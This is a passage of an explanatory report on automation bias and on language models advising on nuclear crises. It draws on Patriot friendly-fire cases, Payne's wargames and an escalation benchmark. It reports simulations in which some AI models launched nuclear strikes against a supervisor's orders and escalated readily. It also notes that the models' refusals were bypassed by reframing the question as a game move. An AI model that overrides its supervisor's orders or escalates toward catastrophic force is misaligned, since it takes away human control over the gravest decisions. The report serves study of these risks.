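Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). After recording their hypotheses, they asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and offered them advice from either a person or an AI system.

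People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to accept it too readily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their understanding. The answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

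The study appeared in 2024, but its survey dates from a time when far fewer people had used a language model. Many respondents who knew nothing about AI then will have learned a little since, which, according to the study's results, would make them more likely to trust it too much. A president who has used a chatbot and had a few briefings may be in the same position.

Military personnel may do better than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that a group from the US Military Academy was less prone to automation bias and more realistic about AI. The authors describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they think training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. They add that a failure may come from senior officers' decisions about how to use a system rather than from the operator's bias.

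### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado that was returning to base. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery's own crew.

The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation in 2004. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified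 the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that its equipment had reported as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), nobody had decided to shoot. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so his order in effect authorised it to fire, and it did so as soon as the launchers were ready.

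The crews had good reasons to trust the Patriot. It also shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in those weeks, and a crew that hesitated over a real missile might have died.

### How far a president resembles them

The volunteers in the experiments lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft, whereas a president would know that millions of people might die if he was wrong. This might make him more careful, or it might make him cling to whatever advice sounded most certain. The volunteers could also see that their adviser was a machine. A president would hear from a general who had heard from a warning crew, so the bias might already have affected the advice before he joined the call, and he would think he was trusting an experienced officer.

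Patriot crews are a closer match for the officers who assess a missile warning. Both work with a screen, a short deadline and rules about what to report. But the Patriot crews could fire by themselves, while a warning officer can only pass the alarm to other people, who then have a chance to question it. Groups can correct one member's mistake, but they can also become more confident because everyone has seen the same screen. *What is Human in Judgment?* proposes testing teams in the laboratory.

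The evidence shows that automation bias has killed people in combat, but not how likely a president would be to accept a false warning.

### Dismissing a correct warning

People also ignore correct information from machines. On 7 December 1941, a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry about it.

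Doubting a tool's yes-or-no answers reduces mistakes only if the person rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If a tool is right in 90 out of 100 cases, someone who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. Someone who rejects half of its wrong answers, but also 5 per cent of its right ones, makes 9.5 mistakes (5 + 4.5), which is barely better. If they reject 10 per cent of its right answers, they make 14. To do better than always following this tool, a person must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With a tool that is right 99 times in 100, they must be more than 99 times as likely.

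Alarms of nuclear attack are different because attacks are so rare. In the worked example for past false alarms, only about 9 per cent of single-sensor alarms were real. A president who has learned to trust AI from tools that are usually right would be too ready to trust such an alarm.

A government whose arsenal might not survive an attack has more reason than others to worry about algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it outperforms people, and it will probably train its officers to resist that tendency.

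### Early tests of language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five language models control of invented countries. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all from 2023. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. All five models escalated at first, sometimes with little warning. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

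Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. In simulations, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer. These results would matter most if the software could act by itself. A model that only writes briefings cannot launch a strike, though it can still give bad advice.

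Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that the game had no nuclear options and report that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, goes further, calling the models significantly more aggressive and adding that their play did not adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. The main advantage of Lamparth's study is that it included people, because without a human comparison nobody can tell whether a model is more aggressive than the advisers a president already has.

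### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from December 2025. All three developers have since released newer models. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

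On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described only in words. These ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

The table gives the highest levels each model reached. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. The counts are calculated from Payne's percentages.

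| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2, both by simulated accident |

News coverage of these games often quoted a figure of 95 per cent, or 20 games out of 21. Payne uses this figure in one passage for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and in another for the share that "saw tactical nuclear use". The King's College London press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives the second version.

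That second count may overstate tactical use. It includes every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, and two of those actions are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before doing so. A game in which a leader threatened the enemy's cities without firing anything would therefore count as tactical use. Payne mentions three cases of strategic threats made before anyone had used a weapon, but does not say whether a strike followed in those games.

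Simulated accidents also make the figure harder to interpret. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would raise it by one to three steps. A nuclear threat was one step below a limited strike, so an accident could turn it into nuclear use. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games. The post argues that the two cases of full nuclear war by GPT-5.2 should not be treated as evidence of the model's willingness, since it had chosen a lower level both times. The rate of deliberate nuclear use was probably below 95 per cent, though still very high.

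The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, both leaders were told that an enemy strike was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore only have been following the instructions well. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, but these usually meant losing territory.

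### Deadlines and forecasts

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's play changed the most. Without a deadline, it typically escalated no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it typically escalated at least to threatening cities, and it won six of eight games.

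The deadline meant that losing would soon become permanent, but GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to analyse each turn as before. Its situation therefore differed from that of a president with six minutes to decide, and the result does not clearly support giving leaders more time. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, some of which described much graver dangers. The result shows that a model can seem restrained in one test and not in the next, so a government that tested its AI adviser only in slow crises might be badly surprised by how it behaves under a deadline.

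The forecasts are closer to what an adviser would do. Claude's were the most accurate on average, but about 6 per cent of them were still far too low, compared with 11 per cent of GPT-5.2's. In one game, Gemini wrote in its analysis that its opponent's repeated bluffs might be hiding a real strategic strike, but forecast only another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose the final warning, and an accident turned it into a full attack. An official who read only the forecast would have missed the more useful sentence in the analysis.

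### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings whose records are not in the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that these games provide evidence about language models and very little about how people would behave.

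League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the game lead AI players to escalate. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and they ran their own border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries played by AI. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side got extra tactical weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

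They ran each version only a few times, and their players described moves in their own words instead of picking from a list, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's games mattered. If they are right about goals, part of the danger comes from what officials ask. An aide who types "how can we win this crisis?" may get more aggressive advice than one who asks how to end it.

The language and framing of a question can change what an AI model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which a nuclear launch was always the best move under the rules. Some recommended the launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in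 a game. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard, because a war planner could reframe a question in the same way without intending to bypass them.

### The same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger test in August 2026. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models came out between April 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones have since appeared.

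This format is closer to advice than Payne's games were, because the model recommends a course of action to a named state. For escalation, the model had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have given 40 per cent.

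Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did. These results differ sharply from those of Payne's games, although GPT-5.2 was tested in both. Unlike the games, the benchmark had no opponent, no territory to win and no earlier moves, so the two results do not contradict each other. Neither gives a general rate at which models turn to nuclear weapons.

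The repeated answers may matter more to a president than the averages. The table covers the escalation questions.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear in some answers, not in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
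| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

On about a quarter of the questions, whether the model recommended a nuclear option depended on which run the adviser read. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. An organisation could reduce the variation by removing the randomness, but it would then see the same answer repeated and might mistake that for certainty. A more consistent model is also not necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent and recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

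In scenarios that differed only in the country being advised, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different doctrines and weaknesses. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices significantly for three of the eight models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

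Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Experts might also disagree with one another on more than half the questions, or change their minds if asked again a week later. But a president usually knows which of his advisers are hawks, and he can ask an adviser who changes his mind to explain why.

### What no simulation has tested

No public evidence shows that any state lets a language model recommend a launch. A military that wanted such a tool would add its own instructions, secret documents and software to a model, and Jensen and colleagues warn that the result might behave differently from the models they tested. The tool would also have to work in a crisis unlike any in its training texts. League and Dawson describe a set of Napoleonic games in which the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

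These studies also leave out the person who receives the advice. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and nobody had to make a decision after reading the benchmark's recommendations. A cautious president might ignore reckless advice, while a frightened one might follow a single bad answer from a model that usually gives mild ones. To test how AI advice affects people's decisions, researchers would have to put people in a simulated nuclear crisis, give only some of them AI advice, and make some of that advice wrong. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental wargames on how such tools might change a nuclear crisis. It cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a nuclear exchange and helped turn officials away from the idea that they could control escalation.

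### What would keep the decision with people

*Independent data* has the best evidence behind it. Officers exposed past false alarms by checking a second sensor, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little other data to check. The principle is harder to apply to a language model's advice, because no sensor can measure an adversary's intentions. A president's staff could still compare several developers' models, much as Hays suggests for warning software. In the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on the escalation questions, so the models would often disagree. If Panda and Reddie are right, agreement between models would be weak evidence that their advice is sound, because they have learned from much the same books.

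*Visible uncertainty*, which means showing leaders how much a model's answers vary, is easy to provide, but no study yet shows that it improves their decisions. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an aide who asks once will probably not see that answer. An aide who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and an aide who wants that answer can keep asking until it appears. A rule could fix the number of runs and require the briefing to show all of them, with the reasons against each option. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that presentation matters, since people responded to how competent an adviser sounded.

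A percentage on the screen could make matters worse. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who learns from an AI system that a launch is 94 per cent probable but cannot reconstruct why. Like the forecasts Peters proposes, the number would look precise, but there would be too few real cases to check it against. Seeing the separate sensor readings would give the official more to question.

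*Time to dissent* matters because an objection is useless once the order has been sent. The Tornado would probably have survived a short delay. Nazir and Imtiaz support a "default-to-delay" proposal, under which strange or contradictory data would automatically slow the procedure instead of raising the alarm. They compare it to what Petrov did by instinct but offer no test of it. An enemy could also exploit such a delay by feeding the system strange data just before a real attack. Someone on the call must also be willing to object, and a junior officer may not want to contradict both a computer and a general.

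A list of options that includes waiting would help a hurried president. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. They mostly proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 alternatives across all subjects included a nuclear element. This is modest evidence that a fixed list hides useful advice. The staff who write the question could also ask for the strongest argument for waiting.

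*Practice with a machine that is wrong* is the condition that a government could check most directly. The Tornado investigators criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Military Academy results suggest that better training helps. In exercises, Strategic Command could give participants a mix of false and correct assessments, without saying which were which, and record how many of each they rejected. The team's review would be useful only if it rejected a larger share of the false assessments than of the correct ones. The president would have to take part, as the person who authorises the launch.
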